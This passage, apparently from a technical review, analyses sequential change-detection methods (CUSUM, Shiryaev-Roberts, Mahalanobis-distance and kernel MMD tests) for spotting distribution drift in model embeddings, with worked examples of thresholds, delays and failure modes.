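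Whether Pollak's rule is exactly optimal remained open for more than two decades. *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) showed that it is not, using a counterexample in which a carefully chosen fixed starting value does better than the random one. Tajer (2026), in *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection*, solved the general problem by characterising the smallest achievable delay for every finite run length and constructing rules that come as close to it as desired. These rules resemble Shiryaev-Roberts, but the amount added at each step and the threshold may both change over time. In one model with binary observations, the optimum is strictly better than any Shiryaev-Roberts rule with a constant threshold.

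The choice between the two classical rules matters less for an operator. The CUSUM is also first-order optimal under Pollak's criterion, according to the review *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). *Beyond boundaries* reports a comparison in which the CUSUM was faster at detecting changes soon after the start and Shiryaev-Roberts was faster for later ones. If the monitor restarts after every false alarm and the change comes only after many of them, Shiryaev-Roberts is exactly optimal.

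All these theorems assume independent observations and complete knowledge of both Q₀ and Q₁. Someone monitoring embeddings has a sample from Q₀ and usually nothing from Q₁. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov (2026), in *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE*, try to address this by summarising each window of latent vectors as one number and feeding it to a Shiryaev-Roberts rule. They replace the unknown likelihood ratio with an average over an assumed range of drift strengths. They cite Pollak's theorem for the rule's near-optimality, but that theorem concerns the true likelihood ratio and a random start. It also doesn't cover any information lost by reducing a window to a single number.

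### A false-alarm guarantee for any running sum

The guarantee on false alarms carries over to sums of other scores, including distances. Let X_w be the increment in window w, here the squared distance minus the slack, and let the sum be S_w = max(0, S_{w−1} + X_w). For simplicity, the threshold h is now constant, unlike the simulated sequence of thresholds in the previous section. Suppose that in the nominal regime the increments are independent with the same distribution, and that some θ > 0 satisfies

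E[exp(θX)] = 1.

Then the average run length is at least exp(θh). The proof borrows the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion, with exp(θX) in place of the likelihood ratio:

1. Let R₀ = 0 and R_w = (1 + R_{w−1}) exp(θX_w). Given the past, the expected value of R_w is 1 + R_{w−1}, so R grows by exactly 1 per window on average. This remains true if the process stops at the alarm time T or at a fixed window w, whichever comes first. Hence E[min(T, w)] = E[R_min(T, w)].
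2. Written out, R_w is the sum of exp(θ(X_k + … + X_w)) over all starting windows k up to w. When S_w is positive, it equals one of these partial sums, the one that starts after the last reset. Therefore R_w ≥ exp(θS_w), and at the alarm R_T ≥ exp(θh).
3. It follows that E[min(T, w)] ≥ exp(θh) · P(T ≤ w). As w grows, P(T ≤ w) tends to 1 and the left side tends to the average run length. (If P(T ≤ w) did not tend to 1, the run length would be infinite anyway.)

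The proof does not use Q₁, so the operator can set the threshold without knowing what drift to expect. For Page's original CUSUM, θ is 1 because the likelihood ratio has mean 1 in the nominal regime, so a threshold of log(γ) is always high enough.

The guarantee tends to be conservative because the sum usually jumps past h instead of landing on it. For example, if the increments are standard normal values minus 0.5, then θ = 1 and a threshold of 5 guarantees a run length of at least exp(5), or 148, while the actual run length is about 930. Itkin uses exp(θh) to approximate the run length, but this is only safe for the logarithm of the run length. Squared distances have a heavier upper tail than normal values, so their sum jumps further past h, and the thresholds calculated below are probably higher than those simulation would give.

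This bound, like any bound on the average run length, does not make the test anytime-valid or rule out false alarms bunched at the start. But for independent data and long average run lengths, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that the time to a false alarm under the popular procedures is approximately exponential. The chance of a false alarm in a period much shorter than the average run length is then roughly the period divided by the average run length.

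### The approximate delay

After the change, the sum rises by E[s | change] − q per window on average, where s is the monitored distance (squared in this example) and q the slack. If this difference is positive and the sum starts at zero, it reaches h after about

h / (E[s | change] − q)

windows. The formula ignores two things. Resets to zero can only raise the sum, so S_T is at least as large as the total of the increments up to the alarm. By Wald's identity, that total has an expected value of E[T] times the average increment. At the alarm, S_T equals h plus the overshoot, the amount by which the sum passes the threshold. The expected delay is therefore at most h plus the average overshoot, divided by the average increment.

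Grattarola and colleagues state the formula as a strict upper bound and omit the overshoot, which is accurate when increments are small compared with h. In the worked example, the average increment is 5 and the threshold is about 22, so overshoot can add roughly one window to the delay. However, the threshold is conservative, and a lower one would be enough for the same run length and would shorten the delay.

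Substituting h = log(ARL)/θ gives a delay of log(ARL) divided by θ(E[s | change] − q). This is Lorden's formula with the rate of evidence θ(E[s | change] − q) in place of D. Itkin proves that this rate never exceeds D, the divergence of the observations being scored, and equals D only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio, up to scaling and a constant.

### The worked example continued

For M = 3 and a slack of 4.11, the condition on θ can be written out with the chi-squared distribution:

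(1 − 2θ)^(−3/2) = exp(4.11 θ), so θ ≈ 0.243.

An average run length of 200 windows requires a threshold of h = log(200)/0.243 = 21.8. The shift of 0.5 raises the sum by 4.99 per window, which gives a delay of 4.4 windows, or 109 observations. For a run length of 2,000 windows, h is 31.3 and the delay is 6.3 windows. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 47 observations to the delay, and another tenfold reduction would add the same amount.

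The delays of 109 observations and Lorden's 68 both correspond to one false alarm per 5,000 observations, since 200 windows of 25 make 5,000. By these first-order formulas, not knowing the drift in advance lengthens the delay by 60 per cent. The loss of evidence is larger. The distance provides 0.243 × 4.99 = 1.21 nats per window, while a test designed for the exact coordinate, direction and size of the drift gets 25 × 0.125 = 3.13 nats from 25 observations. The windowed test makes up part of this loss because it can raise an alarm only once every 25 observations, so it needs log(200) = 5.3 nats to keep false alarms rare, instead of log(5,000) = 8.5.

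### Choosing the window

Window sizes should be compared at the same rate of false alarms per observation. A rate of one per 5,000 observations corresponds to a run length of 1,000 windows when each window holds 5 observations, and 40 windows when each holds 125. The table keeps N = 1,000, M = 3 and the slack of 4.11.

| Window size n | Threshold h | Smallest shift that accumulates | Delay for a shift of 0.5 | Delay for a shift of 2 |
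|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.4 | 0.47 | about 1,050 observations | about 10 |
| 25 | 21.8 | 0.21 | 109 observations | 25 |
| 125 | 15.2 | 0.10 | 125 observations (one full window) | 125 |

Windows of 5 do badly on the shift of 0.5 because this shift is barely larger than the smallest one that makes the sum accumulate. It raises the expected squared distance to 4.24, only 0.14 above the slack, and the formula divides by this difference. The resulting upper bound of 1,050 is very loose. A single increment has a standard deviation of 3.3, so chance fluctuations carry the sum to the threshold long before the average rise would. An approximation that includes these fluctuations gives a delay of about 370 observations, still more than three times the delay of windows of 25. This matters for the experiments of Grattarola and colleagues, whose rule for the window size can give windows this short.

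With windows of 125 observations, the formula gives 0.6 windows, but the test cannot raise an alarm before the first window is complete. That window is enough in about six cases out of seven. The last column shows how such a long window delays detection of large shifts. A shift of 2 standard deviations would be obvious after 10 observations, but the test cannot signal it until 125 have arrived.

These delays assume that the change occurs at the start of a window. If it occurs halfway through, the window's mean moves only half as far and the expected squared distance rises by a quarter as much. With windows of 125 observations, waiting for the next window to start adds about 60 observations to the delay on average, although a shift of 0.5 sometimes triggers an alarm in the window containing the change.

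A window of 25 is a reasonable compromise for moderate shifts, but no size is best for all of them. Jiang and Bodenham describe the same trade-off for detectors that gradually forget old data. Their detector adjusts how quickly it forgets as data arrive, so the rate doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

### Choosing the slack

The slack determines which drifts the test is tuned to. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best slack is δ/2 for a single normal coordinate whose shift δ has a known direction. This follows from the log-likelihood ratio δ(x − δ/2). Grattarola and colleagues cite a quality-control rule that applies the same idea to distances by setting the slack to the nominal average plus half the expected increase. The rule is not exactly optimal for squared distances, as the next table shows for windows of 25 and a run length of 200 windows.

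| Slack | Threshold h | Smallest shift that accumulates | Delay for 0.5 (windows) | Delay for 0.3 (windows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 39.0 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 23 |
| 4.11 | 21.8 | 0.21 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 4.97 | 15.8 | 0.28 | 3.8 | 69 |
| 6.05 | 13.2 | 0.35 | 4.3 | does not accumulate |

The half-increase rule gives 6.05 for a shift of 0.5. The delay formula gives 4.97 as the best value, but this saves only about half a window compared with 4.11, the 0.75 quantile that Grattarola and colleagues chose. If the shift is 0.3 instead, 4.97 is much worse than 4.11, and 6.05 no longer works at all. The 0.75 quantile is therefore a sensible default for an operator who doesn't know how large the drift will be. The 69 windows are again an overestimate, for the same reason as the 1,050 observations above.

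That default becomes less sensitive as the number of coordinates grows, because each coordinate adds noise to the distance whether or not it carries any of the drift. For M = 64, the 0.75 quantile is 71.2, which exceeds the nominal average of 64 by 7.2 instead of 1.1. A shift confined to one coordinate must then exceed 0.54 standard deviations to accumulate in windows of 25, so the shift of 0.5 would no longer do so. For the chest X-ray embeddings with 1,024 numbers, the shift would have to exceed 1.1 standard deviations.

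The proof above gives a further reason not to set the slack at the nominal average, which is 3 in the example. If the slack is set there, the nominal increments average zero and E[exp(θX)] exceeds 1 for every θ > 0. The condition E[exp(θX)] = 1 then has no positive solution, so the exponential guarantee no longer holds. The run length grows only with the square of the threshold, and at h = 21.8 it falls to roughly 100 windows even with perfect calibration.

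A small calibration error makes this worse. If the estimated variances are 2 per cent too low, the squared distances come out 2 per cent too large and average 3.06 in the nominal regime, so the sum climbs by an average of 0.06 per window although nothing has changed. It will cross any threshold h within about h/0.06 windows on average, so doubling the threshold does little more than double the run length. With a slack of 4.11, the same error leaves the average increment at −1.05, and the sum keeps returning to zero. The gap between the slack and the nominal average is therefore a safety margin against errors in the reference sample.

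### Gradual drift

The delay formula assumes that the average increment is constant after the change. Under gradual drift it starts at its nominal value and grows with the square of the shift. Suppose the mean of one coordinate moves by 0.02 standard deviations per window, so that it reaches 0.5 after 25 windows. The average increment in the w-th window after the onset is

−1.11 + (0.02w)²/0.041.

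It stays negative for the first ten windows, so the sum behaves almost as it would without a shift. The sum starts to grow in the eleventh window, slowly at first. Without random fluctuations, it would pass 21.8 in window 23, when the shift has reached 0.46. An abrupt shift of 0.5 took 4.4 windows to detect.

If the drift is half as fast, the alarm comes in window 39, at a shift of 0.39. The test therefore catches slower drift at a smaller shift, but after the model has run on drifting data for longer. A drift that levels off at 0.2 never makes the sum build up, because it stays below the limit of 0.21 set by the slack and the window. Lowering the alarm threshold would not change that limit and would only make chance alarms come sooner.

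## What theory predicts when the assumptions fail

The run lengths and delays calculated so far rest on assumptions that real embeddings often violate. Zambon and colleagues assume that the embeddings are independent and that the reference sample and windows are large enough for their means to be normal. Their chi-squared law also assumes that the estimated covariance matrix is exact. When one of these assumptions fails, the distances are usually too large and false alarms become more frequent. The test can also miss a drift that leaves the distances small, even when every assumption holds. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the earlier set-up of N = 1,000 reference embeddings, windows of n = 25, M = 3 coordinates and a slack of 4.11.

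### An estimated covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix V, and inverting an estimate V̂ introduces a bias. For independent, normally distributed data, Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, give the expected inverse as

E[V̂⁻¹] = (N − 1)/(N − M − 2) · V⁻¹.

The expected squared distance grows by the same factor. For M = 768, a common size for text and image embeddings, the factor is 999/230, or 4.3.

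| Coordinates M | Average with V known | Slack | Average with V estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.11 | 3.01 |
| 64 | 64 | 71.2 | 68.5 |
| 256 | 256 | 271 | 345 |
| 768 | 768 | 794 | 3,336 |

With 64 coordinates, the error takes up more than half of the margin between the nominal average and the slack. At about 90 coordinates, the error takes up the whole margin, and the sum climbs even though nothing has changed. With 768, practically every window raises an alarm, and bringing the average back down to the slack would take about 23,000 reference embeddings.

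If the true variance is 1, an estimate that is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 is correct on average, but its inverse averages 1.33. *Large Covariance Matrices* (2018) derives the same effect for whole matrices, where the errors cancel on average to first order but their squares do not. In high dimensions, the largest estimated variances are also systematically too large and the smallest too small, as *High-dimensional general linear hypothesis tests via non-linear spectral shrinkage* (2018) notes. The Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so it gives the most weight to the directions whose variance is most underestimated.

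For normal data, Hotelling's exact law replaces the chi-squared distribution:

(N − M)/(M(N − 1)) · s_w² follows an F distribution with M and N − M degrees of freedom.

With 768 coordinates, the threshold that one nominal window in 200 exceeds rises from 873 to about 4,400. Using the higher threshold corrects the false-alarm rate of a single window but makes the test less sensitive. The shift in one coordinate needed for the expected distance to reach the threshold grows from 2.1 to about 3.1 standard deviations. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, point to a known result that Hotelling's test is inconsistent when the dimension grows in proportion to the sample size, so more data need not make detection certain. The exact law describes each window on its own, but all windows share one estimate of V, so a simulation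 of CUSUM thresholds should draw a new reference sample for each simulated stream and keep it for the whole stream.

Shrinkage is meant to recover some of the lost sensitivity by correcting the estimated variances before inversion. Its simplest form, the ridge, uses (V̂ + λI)⁻¹. If a direction has a true variance of 0.01 but an estimated one of 0.002, its weight in the distance is 500 instead of 100. With λ = 0.05, the two weights become 19 and 17. A small λ gives a test close to Hotelling's, while a large one gives a test close to one based on ordinary Euclidean distance, according to *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger-Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions* (2026). The ridge also changes the distribution of the statistic. Li, Aue and colleagues (2016), in *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T² test in high dimension*, derive suitable cut-off values and combine several ridge tests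 into one. Robinson and Latimer instead correct each estimated variance by its own amount. In their experiments at a significance level of 1 in 10,000, this raised the chance of detection by up to 50 per cent over leading competitors.

An operator can also reduce the number of coordinates. *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* (2016) describes projecting the data onto a random low-dimensional space and applying Hotelling's test there. Projecting 768 whitened coordinates onto 32 makes the covariance easy to estimate, but keeps on average only 1/24 of the squared size of a shift. Keeping the directions with the largest nominal variance is no safer if the drift lies in the other directions.

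The most general remedy is to set the threshold on nominal data that wasn't used to estimate the mean and covariance. The distances of these held-out windows are inflated as much as those in operation, so the operator doesn't need a formula for the inflation. The drawback is that this requires a lot of data. At an average run length of 200 windows, observing 20 false alarms takes about 100,000 nominal embeddings.

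### An error in the reference mean

If a test ignores the error in the reference mean, the expected squared distance is too large by a factor of 1 + n/N, where n is the window length and N is the size of the reference sample. This hardly matters for the very short windows that Grattarola and colleagues use. But when the reference sample is only as long as one window, as when an operator compares this week with last week, the expected squared distance doubles from 3 to 6, well above the slack.

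Including the term 1/N corrects the average over all possible reference samples, but an operator has only one sample, and the error in that sample is the same in every window. With N = n = 25 and a known covariance, about 16 per cent of reference samples have a mean far enough from the true mean that the expected distance exceeds 4.11 even with the term included. In those cases the sum climbs steadily from the first day.

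Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, studied how estimating the mean from reference data affects a one-sided CUSUM on normal observations. Its threshold would give an average run length of 100 if the mean were known. Estimating the mean changed the average run length substantially, even with 1,000 reference observations. By a standard approximation, the average run length is between about 75 and 134 for 95 per cent of reference samples of that size, and between about 43 and 266 for 95 per cent of samples with only 100 observations.

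Adjusting the threshold so that the run length is correct on average over reference samples does not solve this. A few lucky samples produce very long run lengths and pull up the average, so Gandy and Kvaløy found that the adjustment actually allowed more short ones. They recommend a threshold that guarantees the target with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, by means of a bootstrap:

1. Treat the reference sample as if it were the whole population, and draw many new samples of the same size from it with replacement.
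2. For each new sample, find the threshold an operator would choose who had only that sample.
3. Find the threshold actually needed when the monitor uses that sample's mean but the data come from the original reference sample.
4. Raise the original threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90 per cent of cases.

They found that detection was only modestly slower. For a chart of variances, *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) reports that wider limits controlled the overall false-alarm probability, but smaller reference samples still made very early false alarms more likely. The paper recommends a reference size of at least 100. For charts that judge each observation separately, *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) shows that the run length is still geometric once the reference sample is fixed, but its mean depends on the sample drawn.

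### Short windows and irregular data

The central limit theorem's normal approximation is most accurate near the centre of a distribution, but alarm thresholds lie in the tails. The table uses a single coordinate with an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few large ones. It compares the false-alarm probability for one window under the normal approximation with the actual probability, assuming the mean and variance are known.

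| Window size | Promised 5% | Promised 0.5% | Promised 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.3% | 0.22% |
| 25 | 4.8% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.55% | 0.02% |

Windows of five give 22 times too many false alarms at the 0.01 per cent level, though they would seem long enough if checked only at the 5 per cent level. The relative error grows roughly with the cube of the distance from the centre and shrinks only with the square root of the window size.

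Clusters of unequal size cause a similar problem. Suppose 1 per cent of a hospital's X-rays are of children, and one coordinate of the embedding equals 10 for them and 0 for everyone else. If a window of 25 images includes two of children, its average is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, a deviation at least this large would occur in one window in 2,300, but it actually occurs in one in 39.

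A CUSUM depends less on a single extreme window because it usually accumulates evidence over several. But the exponential guarantee on its run length requires a θ > 0 with E[exp(θX)] = 1. For squared distances of exponentially distributed coordinates, E[exp(θX)] is infinite for every positive θ, whatever the window size, so the guarantee does not hold. Embeddings scaled to a fixed length avoid this problem because their distances are bounded.

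Longer windows improve the approximation but delay alarms. An operator can also simulate windows by drawing n embeddings at random from nominal data, which preserves skewness and clusters. This method works poorly for rare events that hardly appear in the data. Gandy and Kvaløy warn that charts without a running sum depend so heavily on the tails that simple resampling is unreliable for small samples.

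### Dependence between embeddings

Consecutive video frames, or several X-rays of the same patient, have similar embeddings. Let ρ be the correlation between one embedding and the next, and suppose the correlation between embeddings k steps apart is ρᵏ. The variance of a window mean adds up the covariances of all pairs in the window. In a long window, each embedding contributes 1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + … times its own variance, so

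variance of the window mean ≈ (V/n) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The factor is 3 for ρ = 0.5 and 19 for ρ = 0.9. In windows of 25 it falls to 2.8 and 12.3, because some of the correlated neighbours lie outside the window. The expected squared distance then rises from 3 to 8.5 or 37 without any drift, compared with 9.1 for the shift of 0.5 in the worked example. A correlation of about 0.16 is enough to make the sum climb in the nominal regime. Longer windows don't help, because the factor applies to them too.

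One remedy is to estimate the covariance of window means directly, by cutting the reference sample into windows in their original order. But 1,000 embeddings yield only 40 windows of 25. Inverting a covariance estimated from 40 means inflates the distance by a factor of 39/35, or 11 per cent, with three coordinates, and with 64 coordinates the estimated covariance has no inverse.

Thinning the stream is simpler. If ρ = 0.9 and the monitor keeps every 22nd embedding, the correlation between consecutive kept embeddings falls to 0.1 and the factor falls to 1.2. A window of 25 kept embeddings then spans 550 inputs and is equivalent to about 20 independent observations. Averaging all 550 would be equivalent to about 29, so thinning discards roughly 30 per cent of the information.

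A third approach predicts each embedding from earlier ones and monitors the prediction errors, which are close to independent if the prediction model is good. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites a 1995 study of CUSUM charts on such errors. After a lasting shift, however, the prediction adapts to the new level. With ρ = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in the embeddings becomes a shift of only 0.11 standard deviations in the prediction errors. The evidence per observation falls by a factor of 19, the same factor by which the variance of a window mean grows. The remedies can restore the false-alarm rate, but they cannot make correlated observations as informative as independent ones.

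Distances computed from overlapping windows are dependent even when the embeddings are independent. If a window of 25 moves forward by one embedding at a time, each distance still has the correct average, but neighbouring distances share 24 of their 25 embeddings. Over long stretches, the variance of their total is about 17 times as large as for independent distances, so thresholds simulated from independent chi-squared values are too low. In *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features*, Nie and Yue (2026) instead set their threshold with a moving-block bootstrap, which builds artificial nominal streams from blocks of consecutive scores and so preserves the dependence within each block. Shuffling the calibration data would destroy this dependence, which the threshold has to account for. They also leave gaps between the data used for training, calibration and evaluation.

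Daily and weekly cycles need different treatment because they move the mean itself. Suppose a clinic's daytime and night-time patients differ by half a standard deviation in one coordinate, and the reference sample contains equal numbers of both. A window taken entirely from the day or the night then has an expected squared distance of 4.4, which is above the slack. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) calls such cycles reoccurring drift and gives weekday and weekend use of public transport as an example. To avoid alarms from these cycles, an operator can keep a separate reference for each part of the cycle or make each window span a full cycle, although the second option delays every alarm.

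### Changes that leave the mean in place

R-CDT cannot detect a decrease in spread, because the decrease keeps its running sum low. The decrease can also make it miss a drift that it would otherwise have detected. For example, a shift of 0.3 in one coordinate normally raises the expected distance to 5.2. If the variance of every coordinate has also halved, the expected distance is only 3.7, so the sum does not build up.

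A second CUSUM that accumulates unusually small distances would respond to the decrease, though more slowly than D-CDT, which monitors distances from the reference mean. Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, likewise suggest monitoring the length of the vectors for changes in spread. They point out that neither this length nor the individual coordinates reveal a change that affects only correlations. For example, if the correlation between two coordinates with variance 1 changes from 0.9 to −0.9 in flat space, the distances that D-CDT monitors keep exactly the same distribution. R-CDT detects this change easily, since its expected squared distance rises from 2 to 19. But if the coordinates start uncorrelated and their correlation becomes 0.9, the expected squared distance stays at 2.

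*Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes* (2020) reviews charts that monitor the covariance matrix, including some that test the mean and covariance together. Kernel statistics compare whole distributions rather than only their means and covariances.

A change can also affect only how each embedding depends on the one before. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates. In one process, each coordinate equals θ times its own previous value plus noise. In the other, the coordinates also swap places at each step and one changes sign. Both processes have the same mean and covariance, so comparing these measures for individual embeddings cannot distinguish them. However, for θ = 0.5, the variance of window means in the second process is a fifth of that in the first. A test on window means calibrated on the first process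 would therefore raise fewer alarms after a switch to the second, and one calibrated on the second would raise many alarms after the reverse switch. *CHASM* detects both switches by estimating how each observation depends on the previous one and monitoring that relationship.

### Changes the encoder discards

An encoder is injective if different inputs always receive different embeddings. If an encoder is not injective, two different input distributions can produce the same distribution of embeddings, and by Song's result no test on the embeddings can then tell them apart. For example, if an encoder discards colour, its embeddings cannot show that a fruit-sorting machine now receives green apples instead of red ones of the same shape. A model that uses only these embeddings would make the same predictions as before, even if the green apples are unripe and the predictions are now wrong.

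Zambon and colleagues state a condition that excludes this. With d for the distance between two graphs and d′ for the distance between their embeddings, there must be positive constants c and C such that

c · d′ ≤ d ≤ C · d′.

Prototype-based embeddings already satisfy the left inequality. The right inequality also prevents different graphs from sharing an embedding, but Zambon and colleagues prove it only for graphs whose vertices keep their identity over time, such as a fixed network of sensors.

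Even when both inequalities hold, a change can be too small to detect in practice. If C is 100, inputs at distance 1 may have embeddings only 0.01 apart, and detecting such a shift by averaging would take very long windows. A second encoder trained for a different task, or a separate monitor of simple properties such as brightness and image size, can capture some of the information that the first encoder discards.

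### Loss of detectability in high dimensions

More coordinates can make a change harder to detect even when the nominal distribution is known exactly. Alippi and colleagues call this detectability loss. They analysed detectors that monitor the log-likelihood of each observation under the nominal distribution. For normal data, this log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. They define the signal-to-noise ratio of a change as the squared shift in the average log-likelihood, divided by the sum of the log-likelihood's variances before and after the change.

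Their proof holds the size of the change constant, measured by the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence sKL, the sum of the divergences in both directions. The average log-likelihood can shift by at most sKL. Its nominal variance is M/2, because half of a chi-squared variable with M degrees of freedom has that variance. It follows that

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ 2 · sKL² / M.

A shift of one standard deviation in a single normal coordinate has an sKL of 1. The bound is then 0.2 for 10 coordinates and 0.0026 for 768.

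Alippi and colleagues tested changes of this size by comparing 500 observations from before the change with 500 from after. They used simulated normal data with up to 128 dimensions, wine measurements with 11 and particle-physics data with 50. By about 10 dimensions, the probability of detection had fallen by almost half. Estimation error made this loss worse but did not cause it, because the probability also fell when the test used the true distribution.

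The central-limit test is less affected because it averages the embeddings before squaring. In the worked example, the shift of 0.5 raises a window's squared distance by 2.5 of its nominal standard deviations. If the test instead averaged the squared distances of the 25 individual embeddings, the rise would be only 0.5 standard deviations. But the noise still grows with the square root of M. With 768 coordinates and a known covariance, the same shift raises the windowed statistic by 0.16 standard deviations. Restoring the original 2.5 standard deviations would require windows 16 times as long, or about 400 embeddings, and a correspondingly larger reference sample.

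This loss comes from monitoring every direction at once. If a test is designed for the direction of the drift, a shift of 0.5 provides the same evidence however many other coordinates there are. Alippi and colleagues also note that detection can become easier as dimension grows if every added coordinate carries some of the change. Reducing the number of coordinates therefore helps when the drift affects only a few of them and the operator has reason to expect which ones.

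### A reference that keeps moving

A fixed reference eventually becomes outdated, and the operator may want to accept harmless changes. Continually updating the reference accepts them automatically, but it also accepts harmful drift. Suppose each new window counts for a fifth of the updated reference mean, and one coordinate drifts by 0.02 standard deviations per window. The reference then lags the coordinate by a constant 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. This raises the expected squared distance only from 3 to 3.2, so the sum barely responds. After 100 windows, the coordinate has moved by two standard deviations. With a fixed reference, the test would have raised an alarm in about window 23.

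An abrupt change can also go undetected when the reference is updated. After a shift of 0.5, the gap between the windows and the reference shrinks by a fifth with each update. The average increments are positive for only four windows and add up to 8.6, below the threshold of 21.8. Unless chance fluctuations push the sum over the threshold in those first few windows, the shifted data become the new reference.

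Updating does help at the start of monitoring. *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes* describes self-starting charts, which re-estimate the mean and covariance with every observation and so do not need a large reference sample. Khamesi and colleagues find a similar trade-off in how quickly their method forgets old data, since longer memory improves the estimates but slows its response. It is safer to keep the original reference alongside the updated one and measure the distance between them. The operator can then accept a new reference after checking that the model still works on the new data.

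Comparing two recent windows without a fixed reference has a related weakness. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate it with a stream whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. Splitting the stream in the middle gives two halves whose averages differ by only about 5, although the mean rose by 10. Moving the split towards one end describes that end better and the other worse. They argue that, because the change points in real streams are rarely known, an alarm shows only that the chosen windows differ, and drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A fixed reference sample from a period when the model was shown to work partly answers this objection, because one side of the comparison is then known.

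*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows theoretically that common ways of choosing windows miss some significant drifts. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) presents an alternative that attaches the arrival time to each observation in a single window and tests whether the data depend on time. This test doesn't require choosing a split, so a gradual rise counts as evidence even if no single moment separates "before" from "after".

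## Tests that go beyond the mean or the normal approximation

R-CDT can miss a drift that doesn't change the mean of the embeddings, and its thresholds are reliable only if window means are close to normally distributed. Other tests remove one or both of these limitations, but they usually need more computation or reference data, or are slower.

### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two embeddings are. It has to be symmetric and positive definite, which guarantees that k(x, y) is the inner product of two feature vectors ψ(x) and ψ(y), possibly with infinitely many coordinates. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

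k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2γ²).

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets the distance over which it falls.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the mean feature vectors of two distributions. Multiplying out its square leaves only averages of k, so the monitor never has to compute the feature vectors:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

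Here x and x′ are independent draws from the changed distribution Q₁, and y and y′ are independent draws from the nominal distribution Q₀. If k(x, y) is xᵀy, the features are the embeddings themselves and the MMD is the ordinary distance between means. With other kernels, the test still measures the distance to a reference mean, but in a richer feature space. A kernel is characteristic if no two distributions share the same mean feature vector, so that any change of distribution moves the mean. Jiang and Bodenham note that the Gaussian kernel is characteristic.

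Suppose an embedding has one coordinate, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the nominal regime and always 0 after the change. This resembles the faulty camera that R-CDT would miss. With γ = 1, two nominal values have an average similarity of 0.568, two changed values have a similarity of 1, and a nominal and a changed value have a similarity of 0.607, so MMD² = 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355.

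Flynn and Yoo (2019), in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, estimate MMD² from just two new embeddings and two reference embeddings:

g = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁).

In the example, g is 0.787 if the two reference values are equal and −0.078 if they differ. These average to 0.355, as they should. A single g is too noisy to be useful, so the test must add up many.

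### Sequential kernel tests

Flynn and Yoo's kernel CUSUM adds g − δ to its running sum after every second embedding, using a fresh reference pair each time. The slack δ has the same role as q in the earlier tests. The average increment is −δ before the change and MMD² − δ after it, so the sum builds up for any change with an MMD above √δ.

If the kernel never exceeds K, a threshold h guarantees an average run length of at least

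2 exp((h/4K) · log(1 + δ/4K))

observations, and the worst-case delay is at most

2h/(MMD² − δ) + 8K²/(MMD² − δ)².

The run-length bound comes from the same exponential argument as before, with a θ that works for every nominal distribution. This generality raises the threshold and lengthens the delay. For the example, with δ = 0.1 and a run length of 5,000, the formula requires a threshold of 1,267 and allows a delay of about 10,000 embeddings. Solving E[exp(θ(g − δ))] = 1 for the actual nominal distribution gives a threshold of about 29 and a delay of about 230. An operator with a good reference sample should therefore find the threshold by simulation. Even a delay of 230 is long, since someone who knew Q₀ could detect this change from a single value of 0. One reason is that the test compares each new embedding with only two others.

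Several detectors described by Jiang and Bodenham make more comparisons. The Scan B-statistic averages the MMD between the latest block of embeddings and several reference blocks, then divides this average by its standard deviation in the nominal regime. Choosing the block length involves the same compromise as choosing the window length of the central-limit test. The online kernel CUSUM tries many block lengths instead of one and takes the largest standardised value. Both detectors need a lot of computation, since comparing two blocks of 50 embeddings from scratch takes about 5,000 kernel evaluations.

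Random Fourier features greatly reduce the computation that kernel tests need. For the Gaussian kernel, the monitor draws m random vectors ω once, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/γ in each coordinate. It replaces every embedding x with the 2m numbers cos(ωᵀx) and sin(ωᵀx), divided by √m. The inner product of two such vectors approximates k. The monitor can update the mean feature vector with each new embedding, so memory and computing time per step do not grow with the length of the stream. Jiang and Bodenham found that going from 500 to 5,000 random features only slightly shortened their detector's delays. With finitely many features, the approximate kernel is not characteristic, so some changes in distribution do not change any of the feature averages.

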